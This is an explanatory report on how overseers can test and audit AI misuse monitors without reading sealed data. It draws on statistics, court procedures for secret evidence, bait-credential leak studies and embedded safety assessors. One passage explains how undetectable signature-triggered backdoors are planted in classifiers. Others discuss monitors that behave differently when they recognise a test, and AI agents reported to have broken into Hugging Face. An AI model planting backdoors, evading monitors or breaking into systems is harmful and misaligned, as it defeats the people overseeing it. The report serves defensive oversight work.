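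Synthetic data can also hide the faults an auditor is looking for, as it did in Zaccour and colleagues' simulated audits. *P2NIA* (Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion. It notes that an auditor who queries a platform without knowing what its users' data look like will get biased estimates, and that the platform has to maintain an interface that might leak data. Its scheme replaces the repeated queries with an audit on synthetic or local data, which the paper reports was effective against both problems in experiments. The two results may differ because the generators did. Before trusting a generator, an overseer could plant a known disparity in public data and check whether it survives in the synthetic version.

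### Measuring how far the tests are from real traffic

Nobody has to read the bank's sessions to find out whether the test sessions resemble them. A program can run the monitor on both and report how the scores are spread. Nearly all real sessions are harmless, so the right comparison is with harmless test sessions. Suppose the results look like this:

| Monitor's score | Harmless test sessions | Real sessions |
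|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Above 0.9 (flagged) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The share of flags is the same, but 90% of test sessions score below 0.2, compared with only 78% of real ones. An overseer who looked only at flags would miss this difference and think the tests were realistic. A common measure of the difference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the shares of test and real sessions that fall below any one score, here 12 percentage points. With 10,000 test sessions and a million real ones, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about 1.4 points. The difference would matter if the operator lowered the threshold to 0.5, because the bank would get 70,000 flags a month instead of the 20,000 expected from the tests.

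Test sessions and real ones can get similar scores and still differ, because the scores don't reflect differences the monitor hasn't been trained to detect. The bank can also compare simple features, such as session length, language and the number of files opened. A stronger check is to train a separate classifier inside the bank to tell test sessions from real ones, then measure its accuracy on new sessions. If it is right 95% of the time, the tests differ from real sessions in some detectable way. Accuracy of about 50% shows that the tests are hard to distinguish, at least for that classifier.

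The bank's own staff can help find out what distinguishes the invented sessions from real ones. Suppose they read 50 real sessions and 50 invented ones in random order and guess which are which. Blind guessing would score 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so a score of 85 would mean the tests are unconvincing. The staff could report only the score and a general reason, such as that the invented clerks never make typing mistakes. They are good judges of ordinary work, but few of them will have seen an attempted fraud.

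It is harder to check whether invented attacks are realistic, because the overseer has so few real ones to compare them with. The 90 frauds that the monitor catches each month don't help much, since they all scored above the threshold. Frauds discovered another way are more useful. In the earlier example, the monitor had flagged 30 of the 40 frauds that customers complained about, or 75%, compared with 90% of the invented ones. Chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred. The invented frauds are probably too easy to catch, especially since customers tend to notice the clumsier real ones.

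Augenstein and colleagues suggested a way to find what a test set lacks. A model trained on the test sessions could identify the bank's real sessions that it predicts least well. A second model, trained privately on those sessions, would then generate examples for the testers to read. They left the experiments to later work. They also listed faults that affect only a little of the data as an open problem, so this method might reveal an unfamiliar kind of loan application long before a rare fraud.

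### A trigger that no amount of testing will find

Red-teaming can find accidental weaknesses, but it may be impossible to find a backdoor this way, which is a weakness the monitor's maker planted on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could sell applicants a way to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan. The classifier would still pass the bank's accuracy tests because ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits.

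Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can check without the key. The altered classifier checks its input for a hidden signature. If it finds a valid one, it gives the answer the maker wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester can trigger the backdoor only by forging a signature. If that takes 2^128 attempts, a tester who ran a billion tests a second for a billion years would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of succeeding.

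The theorem applies to any classifier, but it requires digital signatures to be secure, which most of online banking also depends on. It also requires that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Under those conditions, the tester cannot find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even with both available to compare. Somebody who has seen several working triggers still can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that backdoors of this kind can survive a little further training.

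Access to the weights removes one of the conditions, because a tester might notice the part of the program that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, in two simple kinds of network, even a tester with all the weights and training data cannot detect a backdoor whose maker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It does not cover large language models, so inspecting a text monitor's weights may still help.

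Inspecting the training would add more. If the maker has to prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, it can't slip in a signature check. The overseer would also have to supply the starting random numbers or generate them jointly with the maker, as the bank and auditor did earlier to choose a session. Proving the training takes considerably more computing than the training itself and is probably infeasible for a large monitor for now. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious difficulty when the client relies on the maker's expertise as well as its computers. The overseer then has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

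Another defence is to alter the input before it reaches the classifier. Random noise can destroy a trigger if the defender knows how large the trigger's changes may be, but a maker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it. For a text monitor, the equivalent might be to have another model rephrase each session first. This would probably destroy a signature that depends on exact characters, but it could also remove evidence of real misuse.

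A clean red-team report therefore can't rule out a backdoor. Backdoors may still be uncommon, and a dishonest operator has easier options, such as adding a friend's account to a list of exemptions. Attestation that covers the settings file would reveal the added account, but only if somebody reads the list.

### When the monitor recognises a test

A monitor may also behave differently in a test because it can detect that it is being tested. The most capable AI models sometimes write that they may be in a test, but those tests examine the model's own behaviour. A monitor judges someone else's behaviour, usually in one pass, and many monitors are much smaller models.

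The concern is greatest for a text monitor built on one of the most capable models. Such a monitor might well notice that a company in a test session doesn't exist. It might then flag the session because it looks artificial, which would make its recall seem too high. It might also sensibly decide that an invented fraud harms nobody and pass the session, which would make its recall seem too low.

An activation monitor is too simple to detect that it is being tested, but it reads the internal states of a larger model that might. If the larger model detects a test, its internal states may change, and the monitor's score may change with them. The overseer would then be measuring how the two behave together in tests, which may differ from how they behave in real use.

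A monitor's ability to recognize tests matters to an overseer only if it changes the monitor's verdicts. Testers can check this by making several versions of each attack, some obviously artificial and some as realistic as they can make them with help from the bank's staff. If the monitor flags 90% of both, recognition is probably doing little harm. If it flags 95% of the artificial ones and 70% of the realistic ones, 70% is the better estimate of the share of real attacks it would catch, and even that may be too high. Asking a text monitor whether a session is a test is less reliable, because the question itself may raise the suspicion.

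### Bait in two million prompts

Testers can also check the promise that nobody reads the data. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a large test of this kind by the security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and working login credentials, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. The researchers then watched for anyone opening the links or using the credentials. Each link and credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it pointed to the route that had leaked it (McDaniel, 2026, *Dragos Canary Study*). The team traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model.

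Attackers had broken into at least three providers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The attackers tested some keys within hours and eventually made tens of thousands of calls with them. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Even if a provider stores nothing, an intruder can copy each request as it arrives.

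On a marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, sellers could read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in, just by turning on ordinary logging. McDaniel adds that one routing service forwarded requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and that several hundred routes passed through a system nobody could identify.

In the finding closest to this subject, systems at a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a ZDR or "no data collection" setting. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as a company that exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them.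 It said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and it has since disabled the mechanism on the routes where it confirmed the problem. But a private link can itself be confidential, and when it is opened, the website's owner can see that somebody has it, so a monitor that reads sealed data shouldn't open links it finds there.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, quickly removed three of them, withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (some only as a precaution) and began adapting the bait tests to run continuously, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) reports that the three removed providers apparently included Phala, which runs models only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Three providers are too few to show whether TEEs help, but TEEs clearly don't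 protect against everything. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in the software that served its models and who, on 8 November, could have watched requests as the server processed them, including some in confidential mode.

A bait prompt is good evidence of a leak if somebody acts on it, but a thief who reads it and does nothing leaves no trace. Two million baits over 2,000 routes average 1,000 per route. By the rule of three, if nobody acts on any of 1,000 baits, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of requests on that route lead to visible misuse. This bound assumes a steady leak. Thieves who copy everything for ten minutes, as some apparently did in October, will escape notice unless a bait passes in that time.

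The bank could plant bait keys in its own stored sessions, where only the monitor should find them. A monitor that looks for stolen credentials might flag these keys, so the bank's security team would need to keep a private list of them. No one with access to the stored sessions should see the list, because they could then steal the real keys and leave the bait alone.

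## How courts handle evidence that one side may not see

If a clerk loses access to a bank's systems because of one flag, somebody has to judge that clerk's case, and an estimate that 8% of the monitor's flags are correct does not settle it. The clerk may not be allowed to see the evidence, because it contains a customer's private information or would reveal what the monitor looks for. Courts have faced this problem for decades, mostly in cases about terrorism, espionage and lawyers' files. Their procedures differ in who reads the evidence and what the person who may not see it gets instead.

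### A judge who reads the documents alone

The simplest procedure is private inspection, which lawyers call *in camera* review. One side says a document must stay secret and gives it to the judge, who reads it alone and decides whether the other side may have it. The excluded side gets the decision and any part of the document the judge releases.

The judge has no stake in the outcome and can order disclosure, which few auditors can do. But the judge hears only one side's explanation. For example, a record might show that a clerk approved a £4,000 payment to the clerk's own brother. The clerk could explain that the brother had repaired the branch's roof and that a manager had agreed to the price, but if nobody asks the clerk about the payment, the judge may take it for fraud.

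In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a case about access to government records, the federal appeals court in Washington required an agency to list what it was withholding and justify each item. The list gives the excluded side something to argue against and saves the judge from reading thousands of pages unaided. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that anyone who wants a judge to search privileged files for evidence of a crime must first present facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the evidence may be there. This requirement is meant to prevent requests based on a hunch.

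A similar rule could govern when somebody may open a flagged session. In the example of a million sessions a month, about 8% of flagged sessions are harmful, compared with 0.01% of all sessions. People could reasonably disagree about whether 8% is enough to justify opening one.

### Summaries in place of classified documents

In the 1970s, American defendants who knew state secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial, which pressured prosecutors to drop the case. Congress responded with the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, under which the judge rules on secret evidence before the trial.

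When prosecutors hold a classified document that might help the defence, they can ask the judge to let them delete parts of it, summarise it, or replace it with an admission of the facts it would tend to prove. The judge can consider that request without showing it to the defence. If the defence already has classified material and wants to use it in court, it must give notice, and the judge holds a hearing on what is relevant. The prosecutors can again offer a summary or an admission instead, which the judge must accept if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". Defence lawyers with security clearance can often read the originals in a secure room, but the judge may forbid them to tell their client what they read.

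Suppose a secret report says that an informant saw the defendant in Vienna on the day of a robbery in Boston. If the prosecution admits that the defendant was in Vienna, the defence has the same alibi without learning the informant's name. But if the defence wants to argue that the informant committed the robbery, it still needs the name.

If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the Act lets the government keep the information secret. But the judge then normally dismisses the charges or imposes a lesser penalty on the government, such as deciding the disputed point against it. In 1989, a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged over the Iran–Contra affair, after the Attorney General refused to let the defence use classified information. By contrast, an AI company that suspends a customer currently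 doesn't have to choose between disclosing its reasons and lifting the suspension.

The Act is weakest at the first stage, where the judge decides, without the defence present, what would help the defence. Defence lawyers can give the judge a private outline of their case, but they have to guess which parts of it the hidden documents might support.

### Special advocates and the gist

In Britain, the government can rely on secret evidence in a civil case through a closed material procedure. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that the other side doesn't see the evidence, and that a special advocate is meant to reduce the resulting unfairness. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the evidence and represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the hearing. Britain introduced special advocates for immigration cases involving national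 security in 1997, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed procedures to civil claims generally.

The advocate can meet the excluded person before reading the secret evidence. Afterwards, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without the court's permission, and the government can see the request and object. The person may still send written messages, but the advocate may only acknowledge them. This is a serious limit because the advocate usually needs to read the secret evidence to know what to ask the person, and by then can no longer ask freely. In the closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine the government's witnesses and argue that some of the evidence isn't secret.

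*A v United Kingdom* (2009) limited the use of secret evidence. Britain had detained eleven men without trial as suspected terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Court of Human Rights held that a special advocate could not usefully help a detainee who knew too little about the allegations to give effective instructions. It also held that a hearing was unfair if the detainee had received only general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret evidence. In two of the cases, the government had disclosed its allegations that the men had moved or raised money, but it kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so the men could not challenge that link. The court found the procedure unfair in those two cases and two others.

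Later that year, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to control orders in *AF (No 3)*. These orders imposed curfews and other restrictions on people who had not been convicted. The government had to give each person the gist of the allegations, a summary specific enough to answer, but it could still withhold its sources and the details of its evidence. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, thought the European decision was wrong and might destroy the control order system, but accepted that he had to follow it.

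Courts have since declined to require a gist in every case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation, and he sued for discrimination. The UK Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a gist, partly because he was seeking damages and his liberty was not at stake. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), the European court accepted by ten votes to seven that a judge's review of secret evidence was enough for an official who had lost his clearance. But in 2010 the English Court of Appeal required a gist for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector. How much people can find out depends on how much they stand to lose, and a suspended software account would probably count as a small loss.

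### Why special advocates refused new cases

The government's best argument for closed procedures is that some cases could not be decided without them. If the government can't use secret evidence to defend itself against a claim, it may have to settle, and nobody learns whether the claim was true. The UK Government's *HM Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* quotes David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, who thought the option should exist for a small category of cases, "for all its inadequacies".

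JUSTICE, a law reform charity, considers the procedure inherently unfair and at odds with a tradition of open, adversarial hearings. In 2012, a parliamentary committee complained that the Home Secretary had refused to let some special advocates see the cases shown to Anderson. The advocates could have tested whether those cases required secrecy.

Parliament required a review of the 2013 Act as soon as practicable after its fifth anniversary. The government commissioned it more than two and a half years late from Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge. It then took eighteen months to respond to his findings, published in UK Government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). In April 2024, before the government had responded, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments. According to UK Human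 Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they were most of the special advocates practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. They blamed the government for failing to provide the support the system needed. The Law Gazette reports that staffing and training were among the points in dispute.

The UK Government replied to Ouseley's report on 29 May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for an election. In the foreword, it praised the report and took it as confirming that the procedure balances fair and open justice with national security. McCullough (2024), writing as a special advocate in *Washed-up*, found the reply underwhelming and said it rejected important recommendations.

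The dispute shows a risk in providing advocates for people whom a monitor has flagged. Special advocates depend on the government for their resources, although their job is to argue against it. If the AI company funded the advocates for flagged people, it could cut their budget after a few successful challenges.

Secret rulings, called closed judgments, also accumulate, and without an archive of them an advocate may not know that another judge has already rejected the same kind of evidence. The Bingham Centre, a research institute on the rule of law, has called for a ban on destroying closed judgments and for periodic reviews of whether they still need to be secret.

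### Filter teams

When investigators search a law firm, they may seize thousands of emails that they have no right to read. The US Justice Department often gives such material to a filter team, a group of government lawyers and agents who aren't working on the case. The team removes the privileged documents and passes the rest to the prosecutors. The law firm may not learn what the team read or why it decided that a document wasn't privileged.

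In June 2019, federal agents searched a law firm in Baltimore for evidence about one of its lawyers and that lawyer's client. They took about 52,000 of the lawyer's emails, and 99.8% of them weren't to or from the client and didn't mention the client's surname. Many were about other clients, including some whom the prosecutors' office handling the case was also investigating or prosecuting. Before the search, a magistrate judge had approved the filter team without hearing from the firm.

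The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against this arrangement in October 2019. It held that deciding what is privileged is a judge's job, and that the magistrate judge should not have handed it to the prosecutors' colleagues. The court was also troubled that the team included people who weren't lawyers and could mark documents as unprivileged. Filter teams also make mistakes. In the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, one team gave investigators tapes of conversations between lawyer and client.

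The ruling didn't ban filter teams everywhere, and other courts have allowed them with more safeguards, such as letting the privilege holder object before anything reaches the prosecutors. But the objection applies to an AI company that promises that only a separate team of its own staff will read flagged sessions. The separation may well prevent casual misuse, but the readers aren't independent, because they work for the same company as the people who want the information.

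### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the court ordered access to AI users' conversations on a scale few courts have matched. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the evidence was in its conversations with members of the public who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

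The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample on its own and hand over only the relevant conversations. In a brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that by the publishers' account only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their claim. The publishers' lawyers replied in a letter that OpenAI's concern for privacy was a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

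Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges rejected both the search proposal and the privacy objection. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people the government had wiretapped, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

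Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers could not have known how much the search had missed. An overseer who sees only a monitor's flags has the same problem. The court's order avoids this problem but exposes millions of conversations unrelated to the case.

Two safeguards are meant to limit the exposure. OpenAI removed or masked names and other identifying details, and it says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that access controls are designed to stop the publishers from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, objects that people can often be identified from supposedly anonymous data. That worry is reasonable for chat logs, because someone who describes an unusual illness and a small employer may be identifiable without a name.

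The first version had instead removed too much. According to the publishers' later motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI delivered it on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang worked out that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. Wang could tell that something had gone wrong without reading the redacted text, so an overseer of sealed data should at least ask how much a redaction tool removes.

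The publishers also allege that about 10% of the sample isn't what they selected. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations because it had kept deleting data, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. (The two figures total nearly 9%, so the 10% may be rounded.) Their expert argues that the replacements made some kinds of conversation too rare in the sample. If OpenAI had published a cryptographic commitment to its full logs before anyone chose the sample, both sides could agree on which conversations had changed, although the commitment wouldn't restore the deleted ones.

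In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). These conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied articles and books (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers allege that OpenAI had already removed personal details from the larger collection by June 2023 and concealed for two years that it could search such data.

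On 9 July, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that the logs contain substantial copying. OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August, arguing that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. At the start of November, the judge had also not yet decided whether training on the articles was lawful (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

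The users whose conversations were handed over had no advocate of their own. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had an interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents. A special advocate for the users, with no stake in who won the copyright case, could have argued for removing health conversations that never mention the news, for example.

### Commitments to sealed surveillance orders

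American judges can order an email company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. These orders may stay sealed for years because nobody remembers to unseal them, and then the public can't find out how many there are.

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park and colleagues proposed a system that lets the public check sealed court orders without reading them. When a judge signs a sealed order, the court posts a cryptographic commitment on a public ledger, which fixes the order's text without revealing it. The investigators and the email company post commitments to their own steps. Zero-knowledge proofs can then show that the steps agree, for example that the investigators asked for no more than the judge had allowed. If an order due to become public after a year is still sealed, anyone can see that it is overdue.

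The design also uses secure multiparty computation to produce national statistics, such as the number of orders signed. Each judge sends shares of the figures to servers run by the regional appeals courts. A dozen courts do the calculation, so some 900 judges' computers don't need to be online at the same time.

The proofs can't show that a judge had good reason to sign an order. Investigators could also ask a company for data informally without posting an entry, so companies would have to refuse any request that had no matching entry.

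A monitor's operator could use the same ledger for suspensions. Each time it suspended an account, it would commit to the alert, the version of the monitor and the reason for the suspension. If the customer later challenged the decision, the operator couldn't replace a weak reason with a better one it had found since.

### A suspended account

Suppose an AI company suspends a twelve-person security firm because its monitor has linked several of the firm's sessions to an attack. The company won't reveal how the monitor made the link, since attackers could use that information. How well the firm can defend itself depends on what the notice contains:

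| What the notice contains | What the firm can answer | What an attacker would learn |
|---|---|---|
| "You broke our usage policy" | A general denial | That something drew attention |
| "Cyberattack, high severity" | That it carries out authorised attacks for clients, without knowing which one is in question | The category |
| "From 3 to 11 November, your account used another organisation's passwords to enter its network" | The client's written permission, or proof that somebody had stolen the account | Which job the monitor caught |
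| The full alert, with the detection rule and threshold | Any of these, plus faults in the rule itself | How to avoid detection next time |

The third notice is a gist. The second is close to the general assertions that the European court rejected in *A v United Kingdom*, and it contains as much information as OpenAI's staff receive under Private Safety Processing. A real attacker would learn more from the third notice than from the second, but would already have learned most of it from the suspension itself.

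A gist doesn't help the firm challenge evidence it can't see. For example, the monitor may have counted one client's passwords as stolen because they appeared in an old leak. A cleared advocate could read the alert and the detection rule, notice this, and ask how many other suspensions relied on the same leak. The advocate should collect the firm's contracts, staff list and work schedule before reading the alert, because questions asked afterwards could reveal the rule. If the text of the firm's sessions is still sealed, the firm would have to let the advocate read it, and would probably do so gladly. A suspended bank clerk is worse off, because the sessions belong to the bank, which may be the accuser.

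If the AI company decides the challenge itself, the account stays suspended even with a gist and an advocate. A neutral decision-maker could order reinstatement. It could also apply the rule from the Classified Information Procedures Act, requiring the company either to provide an adequate gist or to lift the suspension. Some real attackers would then regain access, because the company would sometimes choose to lift the suspension to protect the secret. The company could limit the damage by restoring the account without access to the most dangerous capabilities.

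### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Cleared advocates are realistic only for the most serious consequences, such as a report to the police or the loss of a job, because a court spends months on one case and a monitor screens a million sessions in a month. If the 25 special advocates who refused new cases had taken the 52,000 appeals against Anthropic's bans from the second half of 2025, each would have had about 2,080 in six months, or 16 every working day.

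Advocates could cover more cases by challenging the rules behind decisions. If 400 suspensions depended on the same list of leaked passwords, one successful challenge to the list could reopen all 400. The decision-maker would need to keep its secret rulings where later advocates could find them, as the Bingham Centre wants courts to do.

An operator may also have to act faster than a court usually does. If a thief is using the bank's passwords, the operator may have minutes to respond, so it has to suspend first and hear arguments later. Courts sometimes do this too, such as when they freeze a bank account before its owner knows about the case, but they then schedule an early hearing. An AI company could similarly let a suspension lapse after, say, ten days unless somebody neutral has confirmed it.

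An advocate can test a monitor in a way that is impossible with a human witness, by repeating the event with one detail changed. With a saved copy of version 7, the advocate can add the client's written permission to the session, run the monitor again and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, the original session lacked information the monitor needed. If the flag remains, the monitor may have a fault that affects every authorised test.

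Court procedures also start only when somebody complains or brings a charge, and the victims of an undetected fraud may not know that a monitor approved the session. A standing inspector can look for such cases without waiting for a complaint.

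## Inspectors who see the data and report to people who do not

Britain has had standing inspectors of secret surveillance for years. They work by delegated access, in which a small trusted body reads material that almost nobody else may see, and everyone else takes its conclusions partly on trust. An inspector of the bank's monitor would open flagged and unflagged sessions, judge whether each should have been flagged, and publish the monitor's error rates but not the sessions.

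How far those published rates can be trusted depends on the terms of the inspection. If the operator appoints the inspectors or decides who gets clearance, it can exclude inspectors likely to challenge it. If it picks the sessions, it can pick easy ones, and if it controls publication, it can withhold a bad result. Someone also has to settle disputes about access, and an inspector who hopes for a contract with the operator has a reason not to raise any.

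### Britain's surveillance inspectors

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whom the Prime Minister appoints to oversee phone tapping, undercover informants and other covert methods. When Starmer (2025) presented the Commissioner's latest report to Parliament as Prime Minister, he said this oversight covered more than 600 public authorities. Judges who work with the Commissioner authorise the use of some of these methods, and the Commissioner's office, IPCO, inspects how the authorities use them. IPCO carried out 380 inspections in 2022, fewer than two for every three authorities, according to its *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers*.

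Authorities must also report their own errors. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, an authority that establishes it has made a relevant error has ten working days to tell the Commissioner, and an inspector then investigates. An error counts as serious if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm. The Commissioner must tell that person about a serious error if doing so is in the public interest, and must mention the right to seek redress from a special tribunal.

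In 2020 IPCO investigated 29 possible serious errors and found significant harm in four. Jacques (2022), in *Report published on use of covert powers*, reports that all four involved identifying which customer had been using an internet address, and that three concerned uploads of indecent images. Such a mistake can lead the police to accuse the wrong person. In 2023 IPCO carried out 11 investigations, and the Commissioner judged two of the errors serious enough to tell the people affected. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* describes one as the seizure of migrants' phones and the other as a wrongful arrest.

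These are real results that no outsider could have produced. But the drop from 29 to 11 is weak evidence that surveillance became more accurate, because the count leaves out errors that no authority or inspector notices. The count also depends on how the law defines an error. When reported interception errors rose in 2019, IPCO thought new legal definitions might be the cause.

The public also depends on what the Commissioner chooses to tell it. McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, welcomed the figures in the Commissioner's first report but complained that it left unclear who finds out when a serious mistake happens. IPCO was more specific in the next year's report, which stated that the Commissioner had made eight determinations about serious errors in 2018 and told the affected person in those cases about the tribunal.

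The reports appear long after the events they cover. According to the covering letter in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Commissioner sent that report to the Prime Minister on 24 July 2025. Parliament received it on 16 December. An error made in January 2024 could therefore have gone unpublished for almost two years. An operator that updates its monitor every month would have updated it more than twenty times by then.

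### The list of known abuse images

NCMEC keeps a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, which companies use for hash-matching. Hardly anyone may lawfully look at the images behind the list to check it. NCMEC hired an outside firm, Concentrix, to do so. By NCMEC's account, Concentrix confirmed that 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed met the definition in American federal law.

About one entry in 10,000 was therefore wrong, which is a very good result for the list. The share of flags that are wrong could be higher. If the mistaken entry is an innocent picture that thousands of people have shared, every company using the list could flag those people, while a correct entry may match a file that hardly anyone sends. The audit also didn't check for abuse images missing from the list. NCMEC chose the auditor, and outsiders can't repeat the audit, so they have to trust both organisations.

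### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them embedded assessors.

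Part of their work concerns monitors that watch OpenAI's own models during training and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can read both the model's recorded behaviour and the monitors' records, which an overseer of sealed data cannot do. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves, after an earlier exercise in which METR tried to defeat them.

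Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The access that OpenAI and the assessors describe does not include permission to read customers' sessions. OpenAI's list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with its researchers. Some of the training data may come from consumers' chats, but OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree. The assessors therefore probably cannot read the bank's sessions, and a good report from METR would not show how well any monitor works on those sessions.

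Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for its own six weeks, which start in early December:

| Question | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Where do the assessors work? | On site, with devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides |
| Who chooses them? | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
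| Who pays? | OpenAI covers computing costs; Transluce accepts no payment |
| Who decides what they see? | OpenAI, though Transluce can ask for more and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Who hears disputes? | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
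| Who gets the full version? | The same board committee |

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its most alarming finding concerned one of those models, Transluce would report it to the committee but could not make it public.

Under terms Apollo Research has negotiated, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

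Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible if the problem is a working method of evading a monitor, but harder to justify if it is an error rate.

Critics think the access falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the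 assessors agree. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible assessment.

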